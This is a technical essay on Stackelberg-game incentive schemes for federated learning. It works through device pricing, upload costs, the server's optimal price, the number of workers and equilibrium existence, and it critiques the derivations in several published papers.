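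The researchers also timed 30 small computers (20 Raspberry Pis and 10 Jetson Nanos) connected by Wi-Fi. An upload took 0.16 seconds on average and a training step 0.0049 seconds, so an upload took about as long as 33 steps. Computing and uploading together take 0.021 seconds per step with 10 steps per round, and 0.007 seconds with 70. The model was only about 0.03 MB, and a larger one would take longer to upload and train.

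A deadline can reverse the effect. Suppose a phone trains on 15 examples a second and must return its update within 60 seconds. If uploading takes 10 seconds, it has time for 750 examples, but if uploading takes 30, it has time for only 450. A worse connection then means less training, unless the phone can speed up its processor. The formula of Pandey and colleagues has no deadline for the device, so it doesn't include this reversal.

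### The shortcut for the number of rounds

Replacing 1/(1 − θ) with 1 + θ makes the response formula simple, but the approximation is only good when θ is small:

| θ | Exact factor, 1/(1 − θ) | Shortcut, 1 + θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |

The shortcut understates the number of rounds, and so the cost, by a quarter at θ = 0.5 and by about half at 0.7, the loosest accuracy limit in the paper's simulations. As θ approaches 1, the true number of rounds grows without limit, because devices that make no progress never finish the model, but the shortcut gives only a factor of 2.

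With the exact factor instead of the shortcut, and the same settings as before, the device still trains more when its connection is worse. Its best θ is 0.164 at T = 0.5 and 0.146 at T = 1. In both cases it trains more than the shortcut predicts, since each step of progress saves more rounds.

At T = 1, the device's profit is 0.04 when calculated with the shortcut and −0.004 with the exact factor. A server using the shortcut would expect the device to take part, but the device would be slightly better off staying out.

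The exact version has no equally simple response formula, but a computer can find each device's best θ almost instantly. Yang and colleagues keep the exact factor when they choose the accuracy, processor speeds and bandwidth that minimize total energy. Their algorithm improves one set of choices at a time.

### The missing option to stay out

The model's other weakness is that a device cannot refuse to take part. Pandey and colleagues treat θ = 1 as not taking part, which should have no cost, but their cost formula still includes uploads. The computing term is zero at θ = 1, so the device's cost is 2νT, which is 1.2 at T = 1.2, and it earns nothing in return.

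As a result, the response formula can have a device train at a loss. With ν = 0.5, γ = 1 and r = 2 as before, the device's best θ gives it a profit of 0.33 at T = 0.5 and 0.04 at T = 1, but −0.08 at T = 1.2. The profit reaches zero at a T of about 1.07. At T = 1.2 the formula still gives θ = 0.167, because the device would lose more at any other θ, but the owner would do better by not training at all.

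The missing piece is a participation condition: after finding the best θ, check that the profit is at least zero. This gives a lowest acceptable reward, as it gave lowest acceptable prices for A, B and C. The formula on its own predicts that training starts at a much lower reward:

| Upload time T | Formula predicts some training when r is above | Device earns a profit when r is above |
|---|---|---|
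| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 2.09 |

As a device's connection gets worse, the formula's threshold falls while the true threshold rises. Without the condition, the server would calculate that the devices with the worst connections need the smallest rewards, when they need the largest.

The mistake also affects owners who care mostly about computing. Pandey and colleagues call a device reluctant if ν = 0.1, rational if ν = 0.5 and sensitive (to the quality of its connection) if ν = 0.7. At r = 2 and T = 1, their formula gives a θ of 0.49 for the reluctant device, 0.17 for the rational one and 0.10 for the sensitive one. But the reluctant device would lose 0.09 by taking part, so the server would get no training from it.

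A device's owner may also require a profit above zero. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), a device takes part only when its expected net gain is above a cutoff that the server can't observe directly. The cutoff differs from owner to owner and reflects costs, the device's limits, privacy preferences and other uses of the device. If B's owner won't take part for a profit of less than 2.5, B's lowest acceptable price rises from 4 to 6, as if its upload cost had gone up by 2.5. B still supplies the same amount at any price it accepts. In the same model, the gain from taking part also depends on how many others do, because more participants can produce a better model.

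### Who decides the number of rounds

Upload time affects θ in the formula only because Pandey and colleagues write each device's cost as if its own θ determined the number of rounds, so that training more would save rounds. In the server's part of their model, however, the device with the worst θ determines that number.

Suppose C is stuck at θ = 0.6, so training takes 2.5 times the minimum number of rounds, whatever A does. With ν = 0.5, γ = 1 and r = 4, A's profit is now

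4(1 − θ) − 2.5 × (0.5T + 0.5 ln(1/θ))

The upload part, 1.25T, no longer depends on θ, so A's best choice is θ = 0.31 at any upload time. The response formula would have given 0.102 at T = 0.5 and 0.097 at T = 1. Both values mean far more training than would maximize A's profit. A's connection now affects only whether it takes part. Its profit falls from 0.67 at T = 0.5 to 0.05 at T = 1, and is negative above about T = 1.04.

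The same is true whenever the server fixes the number of rounds in advance. Ten uploads at 0.2 each cost a device 2 in total however much it trains. Like B's single upload cost of 2, they raise the lowest price the device will accept and leave x = p/(2c) unchanged.

Upload costs affect how much a device trains if it uploads every round and its own training can reduce the number of rounds. This is most likely with a single device, or with a few similar ones that the server can require to reach the same accuracy. With thousands of phones, extra training on one phone has almost no effect on the number of rounds, so upload costs are effectively fixed and mainly determine which phones take part.

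## Setting the server's price

Once the server knows how much each device will supply at each price, it can choose the price that earns it the most. Suppose one unit of training is worth v = 10 to the server. At a price of p per unit, device A supplies p/2 units if p is at least 2, B supplies p/4 if p is at least 4, and C supplies p/8 if p is at least 8.

### The best price for A, B and C

The server earns 10 − p on each unit, so its profit is 10 − p times the total supply.

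| Price p | Who trains | Total units | Server's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | A and B | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | A and B | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 6 | A and B | 4.5 | 18 |
| 8 | A, B and C | 7 | 14 |
| 9 | A, B and C | 7.875 | 7.875 |
| 10 | A, B and C | 8.75 | 0 |

The formulas give the profit at prices the table omits. Below 4, only A trains and the server's profit never reaches 12. From 4 up to 8, A and B together supply 0.75p, so the profit is 0.75p(10 − p), which is highest at p = 5. From 8 upwards, all three devices train and the profit falls as the price rises, so 8 is the best price in that range. The server therefore posts 5 and buys 2.5 units from A and 1.25 from B.

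C can produce a unit for 8 and the server values it at 10, so C's work is worth doing. But to hire C, the server would have to raise the price to 8 for A and B as well. It would earn 2 from C's single unit, while its profit on A and B would drop from 18.75 to 12. With these costs, hiring C increases the server's profit only when v, the value it places on a unit, is above about 11.6.

### Why the server pays half

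For a fixed group of devices, total supply is S times p, where S is the sum of 1/(2c) over the group (0.75 for A and B). The server's profit is

(v − p) × S × p = S(vp − p²)

which is highest at p = v/2. The devices' computing costs affect how much the server buys but not the price it pays, as long as v/2 is high enough for everyone in the group to take part.

The server stops at half of a unit's value because, to buy slightly more, it has to raise the price of everything it already buys. Raising the price from 5 to 5.1 increases supply by 0.075 units and the total payment by about 0.76, which is 10.1 for each additional unit. That is more than the unit is worth to the server, although the device that supplies it receives only 5.1 per unit.

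Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, a word Joan Robinson introduced in 1933 to explain low wages. A mining company that is the only employer in a town can hold down wages, just as a lone server can hold down what it pays devices. If a second server also valued A's training at 10, the two would bid the price up towards 10. *Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) argues that a single buyer would also underpay for personal data when a social network's users differ in how much they value their privacy.

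The fraction of one half comes from the squared cost. If a device's cost is cxᵏ, the best price for a fixed group is v/k. A server that values a unit at 10 would pay 3.33 when k = 3 and 6.67 when k = 1.5. When k is lower, supply responds more strongly to the price, so the server pays devices a larger share of each unit's value. A server that assumed squared costs when k was 1.5 would offer too little and buy less training than would be best for it.

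### What the low price wastes

The total surplus is the value of the training minus the cost of producing it. The payment doesn't affect the total, because it only moves money from the server to the devices. The total is largest when every device trains until one more unit costs it 10, which is what the unit is worth. A then supplies 5 units, B 2.5 and C 1.25, the same amounts as at a price of 10.

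| Device | Surplus at p = 5 | Largest possible surplus | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.75 | 24 | 6.25 |
| B | 7.375 | 10.5 | 3.125 |
| C | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Total | 25.125 | 36.75 | 11.625 |

The server's best price loses about 32% of the possible surplus. Most of the loss comes from A and B training half the amount that would maximize total surplus, and about a fifth comes from C staying out. Of the remaining 25.125, the server keeps 18.75, A gets 5.25 and B gets 1.125.

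Game theorists measure this loss with the *price of anarchy*, the best possible total divided by the total when each player maximizes its own payoff. Here it is 36.75/25.125, or about 1.46. *Online Learning in Supply-Chain Games* (2022) finds a ratio of 4/3 in a Stackelberg game in which a supplier sets a wholesale price and a shop decides how much to stock, with demand uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The ratio for A alone is also 4/3 if we ignore its upload cost (25 against 18.75). In both games the follower's quantity changes linearly with the price, and the leader sets a price at which the follower chooses half the quantity that would maximize the total. The upload costs and C's absence make the loss in our example larger.

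A minimum price of 8 would recover most of the lost surplus. The server would post 8, supply would rise from 3.75 units to 7, and the total surplus would reach 35. The server's profit would fall to 14, and the three devices' combined profit would rise from 6.375 to 21. A minimum price normally reduces the amount bought, but it can increase that amount when there is only one buyer. A minimum above 10 would end the trade.

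### Buying speed with a fixed budget

When each device adds value separately, the server can add up what they supply. That doesn't work when the server is paying for speed, because it has to wait for the slowest device. In Sarikaya and Ercetin's model of this case, the server has a budget B for each round, offers each device a price q per unit of processor speed P, and wants the round to finish quickly.

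One batch of training takes c processor cycles (a different use of the letter from the computing cost above). A device earns qP and pays κcP² for energy, where κ depends on its chip. Its best response is

P = q / (2κc)

or its maximum speed, if that is lower. There is no upload cost, so every device accepts any positive price.

The server minimizes V times the expected length of the round plus the total payment, where V is the value it puts on time. If V is large enough, it spends the whole budget. Each device costs it q × P = q²/(2κc), so with K identical devices the payments add up to B when

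q = √(2Bκc / K)

Sarikaya and Ercetin show that equal prices satisfy the mathematical conditions for an optimum. They are also the best choice, because splitting the money equally gives the highest chance that all K devices have finished by any given moment in the round.

Doubling the number of devices halves each one's payment. Because the payment rises with the square of a device's speed, each device then runs at about 71% of its previous speed. When K devices share the budget equally, each takes √K times as long as it would if it received the whole budget.

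The server also has to wait for the last device. The model gives each device's time an exponential distribution, which means that the time a device still needs doesn't depend on how long it has already been working. With K devices running, the first finishes after 1/K of the average time. The next takes a further 1/(K − 1), and so on, until the last one alone takes a full average time. The total wait is the average time multiplied by the K-th harmonic number:

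H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K

Putting the two effects together, the expected time per round is

√(2κc³ / B) × √K × H_K

| Devices K | Slowdown from sharing the budget, √K | Wait for the last device, H_K | Time per round (one device = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 5.11 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 9.26 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 3.60 | 16.09 |

This formula uses an average time of c/P for each device. Sarikaya and Ercetin give it as P/c, both where they set up the model and where they describe the simulation, but that is inverted. A processor running at 500 cycles a second needs 2 seconds for 1,000 cycles. P/c would give half a second, and would mean that a faster processor takes longer. In their formula for the length of a round, P/c is the rate at which devices finish, so the average time is its inverse. The simulated results also fit c/P, because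 a bigger budget shortened training.

When devices differ, the formula has no simple solution, so the server has to search for the prices numerically. With two devices that finish at rates λ₁ and λ₂, the expected wait for both is 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ − 1/(λ₁ + λ₂). If one takes a minute on average and the other takes two, the server waits an average of 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

### The best number of workers

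Under a fixed budget, hiring one device always gives the shortest round. Hiring more shortens training only if it reduces the number of rounds enough to offset the longer rounds. *Tail-Latency-Aware Federated Learning with Pinching Antenna* (2026) calculates the expected training time by multiplying the average length of a round by the expected number of rounds, which is valid if each round's delays are independent of those in earlier rounds.

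*Slow and Stale Gradients Can Win the Race* (Dutta, Wang and Joshi, 2020) gives the number of rounds needed when the server waits for every device. Each round closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the error and a floor caused by the randomness of the batches. The floor is inversely proportional to the number of devices, because averaging over more batches cancels more of the noise. The result holds for models whose error has a single lowest point and for devices that draw on similar data.

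Suppose the error starts at 1 above the best possible, the floor for one device is 0.2, and each round removes 5% of the remaining gap. The server's target error is 0.02.

| Devices K | Error floor | Rounds needed | Time per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | never gets there | 9.26 | none |
| 11 | 0.018 | 123 | 10.0 | 1,229 |
| 12 | 0.017 | 111 | 10.7 | 1,192 |
| 15 | 0.013 | 97 | 12.9 | 1,252 |
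| 20 | 0.010 | 90 | 16.1 | 1,441 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 81 | 31.8 | 2,562 |

Twelve devices are best. With ten or fewer, the error never reaches the target, and beyond twelve, the extra waiting outweighs the saving in rounds. If the error only had to reach 0.04, the best number would be six. Sarikaya and Ercetin's simulation showed the same pattern, with a stricter target requiring more workers. If the server's budget were large enough to pay every extra device to keep the same speed, the best number in this example would be about 17.

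Sarikaya and Ercetin also found in simulation that a bigger budget raised the best number of devices, which they attribute to more money buying computing power from more devices. But in their formula the time per round is proportional to 1/√B for any number of devices. Doubling the budget cuts the total time by 29% whether the server hires five devices or fifty, so the best number should stay the same. The maximum processor speed could explain the difference, because once a few devices reach it, the server can use more money only by hiring others. Alternatively, V may have been too small for small groups to use up the whole budget.

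The server can also avoid waiting for every device. Dutta and colleagues analyze a version in which it hires, for example, ten devices and proceeds once eight have finished. This cuts the expected wait from 2.93 times a device's average finishing time to 1.43 times. However, a server that pays for speed still has to pay the other two devices, and if the same devices always finish last, the model never learns from their data.

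At the other extreme, the server updates the model whenever any device finishes. With ten devices, it updates about 29 times as often as it would if it waited for all of them, although each update contains one device's batch instead of ten. Some of these updates start from an out-of-date model, which raises the error floor. Dutta and colleagues suggest starting with frequent updates and waiting for more devices as training goes on. On CIFAR-10, this reached the same training loss much sooner than waiting for a fixed number of devices.

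*Optimization Trade-offs in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2026) warns against judging such schemes by the number of rounds. A server that minimizes rounds sends much more work to slow devices, so updates arrive far less often, and training can take more wall-clock time than if the server assigned work at random.

### Searching for the right group

In the example with A, B and C, the server had to work out which devices would join at each price. K devices can form 2^K groups, which is 16 for four devices and over a billion for thirty. *A Crowdsourcing Framework for On-Device Federated Learning*, by Pandey and colleagues, avoids checking them all.

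The server again pays r(1 − θ) for a relative local accuracy of θ. It also sets a threshold, θ_th, and drops any device that trains less thoroughly than that. Each device then has an entry price, the reward at which its best response is exactly θ_th. The response formula from the previous section gives

entry price = (1 − ν)γ(1/θ_th + ln θ_th + 1) − νT

For a device with ν = 0.5, γ = 1 and T = 1, the entry price is 1.70 when the threshold is 0.2 and 0.79 when it is 0.4. Both are below 1.95, the lowest reward at which this device makes a profit, so the server should use 1.95 instead.

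Every device gets the same reward, so a reward high enough for one device is also high enough for every device with a lower entry price. This leaves only K possible groups: the cheapest device, the cheapest two, and so on up to all of them. The algorithm sorts the devices by entry price and starts with the whole group. It finds the best reward for buying from that group, a problem with one unknown, and keeps the answer if it is above the group's highest entry price. It then removes the most expensive device and repeats. Finally, it picks the most profitable reward it kept.

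The algorithm applies the same procedure to A, B and C at v = 10. The best price for all three would be 5, but this is below C's entry price of 8, so the algorithm discards that option. The best price for A and B is also 5, which is above B's entry price of 4 and gives a profit of 18.75. For A alone, the algorithm calculates a profit of only 12.5, so it correctly chooses the price of 5 for A and B.

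At v = 12 the algorithm chooses the wrong price. The best price for all three is now 6, still below the 8 needed to bring them all in, so the algorithm discards the group and settles on A and B at a price of 6, for a profit of 27. A price of 8 would bring in all three for a profit of 4 × 7 = 28, but the algorithm never tries a price exactly equal to an entry price. To fix this, the server should search, for each group, only among prices high enough for the whole group, and keep the best one even if it is the lowest of them.

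Entry prices matter even more in *IMFL-AIGC* (2024), which pays devices for data. For any fixed number of rounds, the server's best reward is always one of the devices' threshold values, so the server can check each one and choose the one that gives it the lowest cost. The computation grows in proportion to the number of devices, as in the method of Pandey and colleagues.

The search gets harder when the server has more to choose. In *CoSIFL* (2025), the server picks the devices, the number of rounds and the total reward together, and solving for all three exactly would take too much computation. The paper's approximate method fixes the devices and the number of rounds, solves for the reward, and repeats this for every possible number of rounds. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2024), the difficulty is instead that each device's best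 response depends on privacy choices that other devices don't reveal. The paper replaces those choices with their average, then substitutes the responses into the server's problem as usual.

### What the 22% gain means

Pandey and colleagues report that their method achieves up to a 22% gain in the offered reward. They calculated this for four devices with equally good connections and random values of ν between 0.1 and 0.5, with the server allowing at most ten rounds. For thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, they compared their algorithm with an exhaustive search, which it matched, and with a baseline that sets the reward according to the worst device's response.

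"Gain" here means the reduction in the reward rate the server offers. In a second comparison, the devices' data also differed in how hard it was to fit. At a threshold of 0.2, the server offered a rate of 18 under the baseline and 5.22 under the algorithm, which the paper counts as a gain of 71%.

If the baseline's rate is the lowest that gets the worst device to the threshold, any lower rate must leave that device out, so the saving would come at least partly from buying training from fewer devices. In this model the server loses nothing by doing so, because its satisfaction depends only on the least thorough device in the group. At a given reward, an extra device adds to the bill and can't improve the result. The researchers recognize that too few devices could slow training, and say the server must raise the reward enough to keep at least two, but their formula for the server's satisfaction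 doesn't include the number of devices. In our example, by contrast, the server loses C's unit of training if it leaves C out.

The server utilities reported in the second comparison don't fit the paper's formula either. With a threshold θ of 0.2 and a reward rate of 5.22, paying even one device costs at least 5.22 × 0.8 = 4.18. The server's satisfaction is at most 10, so its utility is at most 5.82, yet the paper reports 8.55. Subtracting 5.22 × 0.2 instead gives almost exactly the reported number, so the calculation seems to have used θ where it needed 1 − θ.

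The simulation shows that the algorithm can match an exhaustive search on a small problem. With four devices there are only 16 groups to check, so the result is little evidence of how much time the algorithm would save on a large problem. The simulation didn't train a model, so a lower reward rate doesn't show that the server would get an equally good model for less money. A fairer test would give both methods the same budget and compare the accuracy of the trained models.

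### Choosing the threshold

The threshold θ_th strongly affects the price. In the second comparison, relaxing it from 0.2 to 0.4 halved the algorithm's reward rate, from 5.22 to 2.60. Pandey and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold before setting the price. A looser threshold admits more devices but accepts less thorough training. They assume that the devices' values of θ are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, and the server picks the threshold that maximizes its satisfaction plus (1 − θ_th) times the number of devices admitted.

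With θ spread between 0.1 and 0.9, at most ten rounds, and one of the paper's settings for the satisfaction curve (a = 0.35, b = −1, scaled to a maximum of 10), the best threshold is about 0.36 for 10 devices and 0.46 for 50. The server would admit about 3 of the 10 and 23 of the 50. The threshold loosens as more devices apply but never exceeds 0.55.

The pricing step counts the server's payment of r for each unit of 1 − θ as a cost, but this calculation counts nearly the same total as a benefit and includes no payments. A server that set the threshold this way would admit devices without considering what they cost, and then pay them all at the next step. It would do better to calculate its profit after payments for several thresholds, and choose the threshold and the reward together.

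## Checking that an equilibrium exists

Sometimes the game has no equilibrium because, for every price the server could post, a slightly lower one would earn it more. Most papers on payment schemes include a theorem that an equilibrium exists, but some of the proofs have gaps that affect the price a server would post.

### What counts as an equilibrium

A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a price p\* and a response rule x(p) for each device, which gives the device's contribution at every price the server could post. It has to meet two conditions:

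- At every price p, x(p) is a best response for the device.
- At every price p, V(p\*, x(p\*)) ≥ V(p, x(p)), where V is the server's profit.

In the second condition, the contributions on the right change with the price. When a unit is worth v = 10 to the server, devices A and B together supply 3.75 units at a price of 5 and only 3 at a price of 4. The server's profit is 18.75 at a price of 5 and 18 at a price of 4, so it prefers 5.

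The first condition also applies to prices the server never posts, which rules out empty threats such as A's refusal to train for less than 8.

*A Stackelberg Game Perspective on the Conflict Between Machine Learning and Data Obfuscation* (2016) states the definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium correctly. A learner decides how much noise to add to data, and its users respond by adding their own. The formula for the learner's best choice includes the users' best responses as a function of the learner's choice.

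### A definition that makes zero the best price

Definition 1 in *A Crowdsourcing Framework for On-Device Federated Learning*, by Pandey and colleagues, has a different condition for the server:

U(r\*, θ\*) ≥ U(r, θ\*)

Here U is the server's utility, r is the reward rate, and θ is the relative local accuracy that the devices choose. On the right-hand side, the reward changes but the devices' responses stay at θ\*.

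In the example with v = 10, A and B would therefore together supply 3.75 units whatever the server pays. The server's profit would be 18.75 at a price of 5, 22.5 at 4 and 37.5 at 0, so the true best price of 5 fails the test. Whenever any device trains, zero is the only price that passes. But the definition also requires each device's choice to be its best response, and at a price of zero nobody trains. Both conditions therefore hold only when nobody trains and the price is at most A's limit of 2. These outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the game in which the server and the devices choose simultaneously, which a binding price is meant to avoid.

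The proof of Theorem 1 in Pandey and colleagues' paper fails for the same reason. They call it obvious that U(r\*, θ) ≥ U(r, θ) for any given θ, because r\* solves the server's problem. But in that problem, θ depends on r. If θ is fixed and some device trains, the server always gains by paying less.

The repair takes one line. Since r\* solves the server's problem, U(r\*, θ\*(r\*)) ≥ U(r, θ\*(r)) for every r, which is the correct condition. The backward induction already uses the responses θ\*(r), so it needs no change. Even the repaired theorem shows only that a solution to the server's problem is an equilibrium, not that a solution exists.

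Other papers make the same mistake. Tu and colleagues hold the follower's choice fixed in their survey's definition of the equilibrium, though they describe backward induction correctly just below it. *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT* (2025), a paper on industrial sensors, also holds the follower's choice fixed, and its equilibrium condition, as printed, compares the server's utility with a device's.

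### When a best price is certain to exist

The standard argument needs three things:

- Each device has exactly one best response at every price, and that response changes continuously as the price changes.
- The server's profit changes continuously with the price and the contributions.
- The range of allowed prices is closed and bounded, meaning that it includes its endpoints and doesn't go on forever.

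The server's profit is then a continuous function of the price alone, so it reaches a maximum on any closed, bounded range of prices. We can limit the price to between 0 and v, where v is the server's value for a unit, because the server never gains by paying more than v.

A device has a single best response if its utility is strictly concave, meaning the curve bends downward everywhere and so has at most one peak. Luo and colleagues use this for the probability q that a device joins a round. At price P, the device's utility is Pq − cq², plus a concave term if its owner wants the finished model. Without that term, the best choice is q = P/(2c), up to a maximum. This q shrinks smoothly to zero as the price falls, because the cost has no fixed part. In Pandey and colleagues' model, the cost curve bends upward wherever θ is below 1, so each device also has a single best θ.

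Some choices, such as the number of servers, must be whole numbers. In *Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks* (2026), a buyer of data from cars chooses the payment, how often the cars transmit and how many servers to use. For each number of servers, the paper finds the best payment and transmission rate over a closed, bounded range, then takes the best of these finitely many results.

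Concavity of the server's profit is useful for showing uniqueness rather than existence. If the profit is strictly concave in the price, there is at most one best price, and it is where the slope is zero, if the slope reaches zero within the allowed range. Without concavity there may be two. At v ≈ 11.61, the server earns 25.28 either by posting 5.81 and hiring A and B, or by posting 8 and hiring all three. A earns 7.4 in the first case and 15 in the second, so the model doesn't predict which amount A will earn.

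Concavity alone does not prove that a best choice exists. For example, 1 − 1/(1 + b) is concave for b ≥ 0 but has no maximum, because it keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* shows that the buyer's utility has a negative second derivative with respect to the buyer's budget. It then concludes that an equilibrium exists where the first derivative is zero, without checking that the allowed range contains such a point.

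Suppose the buyer's utility is λ ln(1 + b) − b, where b is the budget and λ is how much the buyer values training. The slope is zero at b = λ − 1. With λ = 3 the best budget is 2, but with λ = 0.5 the formula gives −0.5, so the best allowed budget is 0 and the buyer gets no training.

Concavity can also fail without invalidating the result. In the industrial sensor paper, the slope of a device's utility is σ/s² − r/s, where s is the length of its update cycle, r is the reward and σ is a positive constant. The paper sets this to zero to get s = σ/r. The second derivative is negative only when s is below 2σ/r, so the utility isn't concave over the whole range. But the slope is positive below σ/r and negative above it, so the paper's solution is still the only maximum.

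### Upload costs make the response jump

B's upload cost makes its response discontinuous, with supply jumping from 0 to 1 unit at its price limit of 4. At that price, B's profit from supplying a positive amount x is 4x − 2x² − 2 = −2(x − 1)², which is zero at x = 1 and negative at any other positive amount. B is therefore indifferent between supplying 1 unit and staying out.

Suppose a unit of training is now worth 7 to the server. If only A trains, the server's best price is 3.5, which earns it a profit of 6.125. If A and B both train, the server's profit is 0.75p(7 − p), which falls as the price p rises above 4.

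| Price p | Who trains | Server's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | A | 6.125 |
| 3.99 | A | 6.005 |
| 4 | A, with B indifferent | 9 if B joins, 6 if it stays out |
| 4.001 | A and B | 8.999 |
| 4.01 | A and B | 8.992 |
| 4.1 | A and B | 8.918 |
| 5 | A and B | 7.5 |

If B joins at 4, the best price is 4 and the server earns 9. If B stays out at 4, there is no best price, because 4.01 is better than 4, 4.001 is better than 4.01, and so on. The server's profit approaches 9 as the price falls towards 4, but never reaches it. There would also be no best price if B tossed a coin at 4, because the server's average profit there would be 7.5.

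The value of 7 is not a freak case. The server often does best by lowering the price until it reaches some device's limit:

| Server's value v | Best price | Is a device indifferent? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 | Yes, A |
| 4 to 5.07 | v/2 | No |
| 5.07 to 8 | 4 | Yes, B |
| 8 to 11.61 | v/2 | No |
| 11.61 to 16 | 8 | Yes, C |
| Above 16 | v/2 | No |

For about two-thirds of the values of v between 2 and 16, the best price leaves a device indifferent. A proof that assumes a continuous response therefore leaves out the most common kind of solution in this example.

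Adding the missing participation condition to Pandey and colleagues' model also creates a jump in the device's response. With the earlier settings (ν = 0.5, γ = 1, T = 0.5), a device stays out until the reward reaches 1.57, then joins at θ ≈ 0.25, which is three-quarters of the possible local improvement.

Their algorithm skips prices exactly equal to an entry price, so it would choose a price of 3.5 for our three devices at v = 7. The server would earn 6.125, nearly a third less than the maximum profit.

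### Which way ties go

Economists have two conventions for ties. Under the optimistic one, an indifferent follower makes the choice that is best for the leader, which gives a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the pessimistic one, it makes the choice that is worst for the leader, which gives a *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium. At v = 7, the strong equilibrium is a price of 4 with B training, and there is no weak equilibrium.

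This difference holds in general. Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games*, prove that a leader with several followers has an optimistic solution if the ranges of choices are closed and bounded, the payoffs are continuous, and the followers have an equilibrium for every decision the leader might make. The result applies even if the followers have several best responses. In our example, the server's profit jumps upward at 4, and the optimistic convention assigns the higher value to the price of 4.

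The pessimistic problem needs a further condition, roughly that a response available at the leader's chosen price is still nearly available at nearby prices. Deepan and colleagues give an example in which the leader has no best choice. The leader picks z between 0 and 1 to minimize z − x, and the follower earns zx, so it chooses x = 1 whenever z is positive. The leader's result approaches −1 as z shrinks, but at z = 0 the follower earns 0 for any x and may choose x = 0, which gives the leader 0. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) likewise finds that the leader's pessimistic problem has, in general, no maximum.

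Optimism about how the follower breaks ties can be justified logically, without assuming goodwill. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector who commits to a probability of inspecting. At one probability the other side is indifferent, and in equilibrium it must then respond in the way that suits the inspector. Otherwise the inspector could do better by changing the probability slightly, and no commitment would be best. Likewise, B joins at 4 in the only equilibrium of our example, because no equilibrium exists if B responds any other way.

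Despite that argument, a real phone owner may still refuse to join for a profit of zero. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They study games with finitely many actions, where the leader may choose among them at random. Von Stengel and Zamir showed earlier that the leader's optimistic and pessimistic values are equal in almost all such games. But Bulinski and colleagues prove that if the leader's best commitment is a random one, it is almost always unstable. The values are still equal because a nearby commitment does almost as well. A price of 4 at v = 7 has the same weakness. The server can get arbitrarily close to 9 under either convention, but at a price of 4 it loses 3 if B stays out.

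### Paying slightly more

In practice, the server can pay slightly more than 4. If it can post prices only in steps of 0.01, it has finitely many to choose from, so one of them is always best. If B does not participate at 4, the best price is 4.01, and the server loses less than 0.01 compared with the ideal.

Game theorists call a follower's response *inducible* if the leader can bring it about by a sacrifice of this kind, however small, as *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) explains. A tiny sacrifice is enough only if the server knows B's costs exactly and B's owner acts on a gain of 0.01. A larger margin covers some error in the estimate of B's upload cost, which is 2 in the example:

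| Price | Server's profit if B joins | Server's profit if B stays out | Highest upload cost at which B joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4.01 | 8.99 | 5.99 | 2.01 |
| 4.1 | 8.92 | 5.95 | 2.10 |
| 4.2 | 8.82 | 5.88 | 2.20 |
| 4.5 | 8.44 | 5.63 | 2.53 |

Paying 4.2 costs the server 0.18 and protects it against underestimating the upload cost by 10%, which would otherwise cost it about 3.

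*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) goes further and protects the leader against any response that is nearly as good for the follower as its best one. Suppose A and B might each choose any response that earns them within 0.1 of their maximum profit. B might then refuse any price up to 4.1. Even above that price, A might train 0.32 units less than its best response and B 0.22 units less. The most the server can guarantee itself falls from 9 to about 7.35.

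A small price increase does not always get the device to supply the amount the server wants. Suppose training costs the device 2 per unit, up to 10 units, with no upload cost, and x units are worth 12x − x² to the server. At a price of 2, the device is indifferent between all amounts, and the server's profit is highest at 5 units, where it is 25. At 2.01, the device supplies all 10 units and the server loses 0.1. At 1.99, the device supplies nothing. To get 5 units reliably, the server has to change the form of the offer, for example by paying 2.01 per unit for at most 5 units.

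Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, constructs similar cases in which the leader does best when an indifferent follower splits its choice evenly between two actions, but any change in the leader's commitment makes the follower choose only one. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) shows the same limit for a defender who protects targets against an attacker. Small changes in the defender's commitment can't always make the option that favors the defender the attacker's only best response. The squared computing cost avoids this problem for A, B and C because each has at most two best responses at any price.

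### Testing a published claim

*Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling* (Javaherian, Turney and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme called FLamma. The server announces a decay factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of a price, and this factor scales how much each device's work counts. Each device chooses τ, the number of epochs (passes over its data) it trains for. Its utility is γωτ − cτ², where ω is a score for how close its model is to the shared one, so its best response is τ = γω/(2c).

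In round t, the server's utility is the sum of γ(ω + τ) over the devices, minus tγ². Putting in the best responses gives

γΣω + γ²Σ(ω/2c) − tγ²

Javaherian and colleagues say that the second derivative of the server's utility is negative for every γ, so the utility is concave and has its maximum where its slope is zero. Their printed formula leaves out the sums, and differentiating it twice gives ω/c − 2t. Restoring the sums gives Σ(ω/c) − 2t. Neither expression depends on γ, and each is negative only when t is large enough, so the claim can fail in early rounds.

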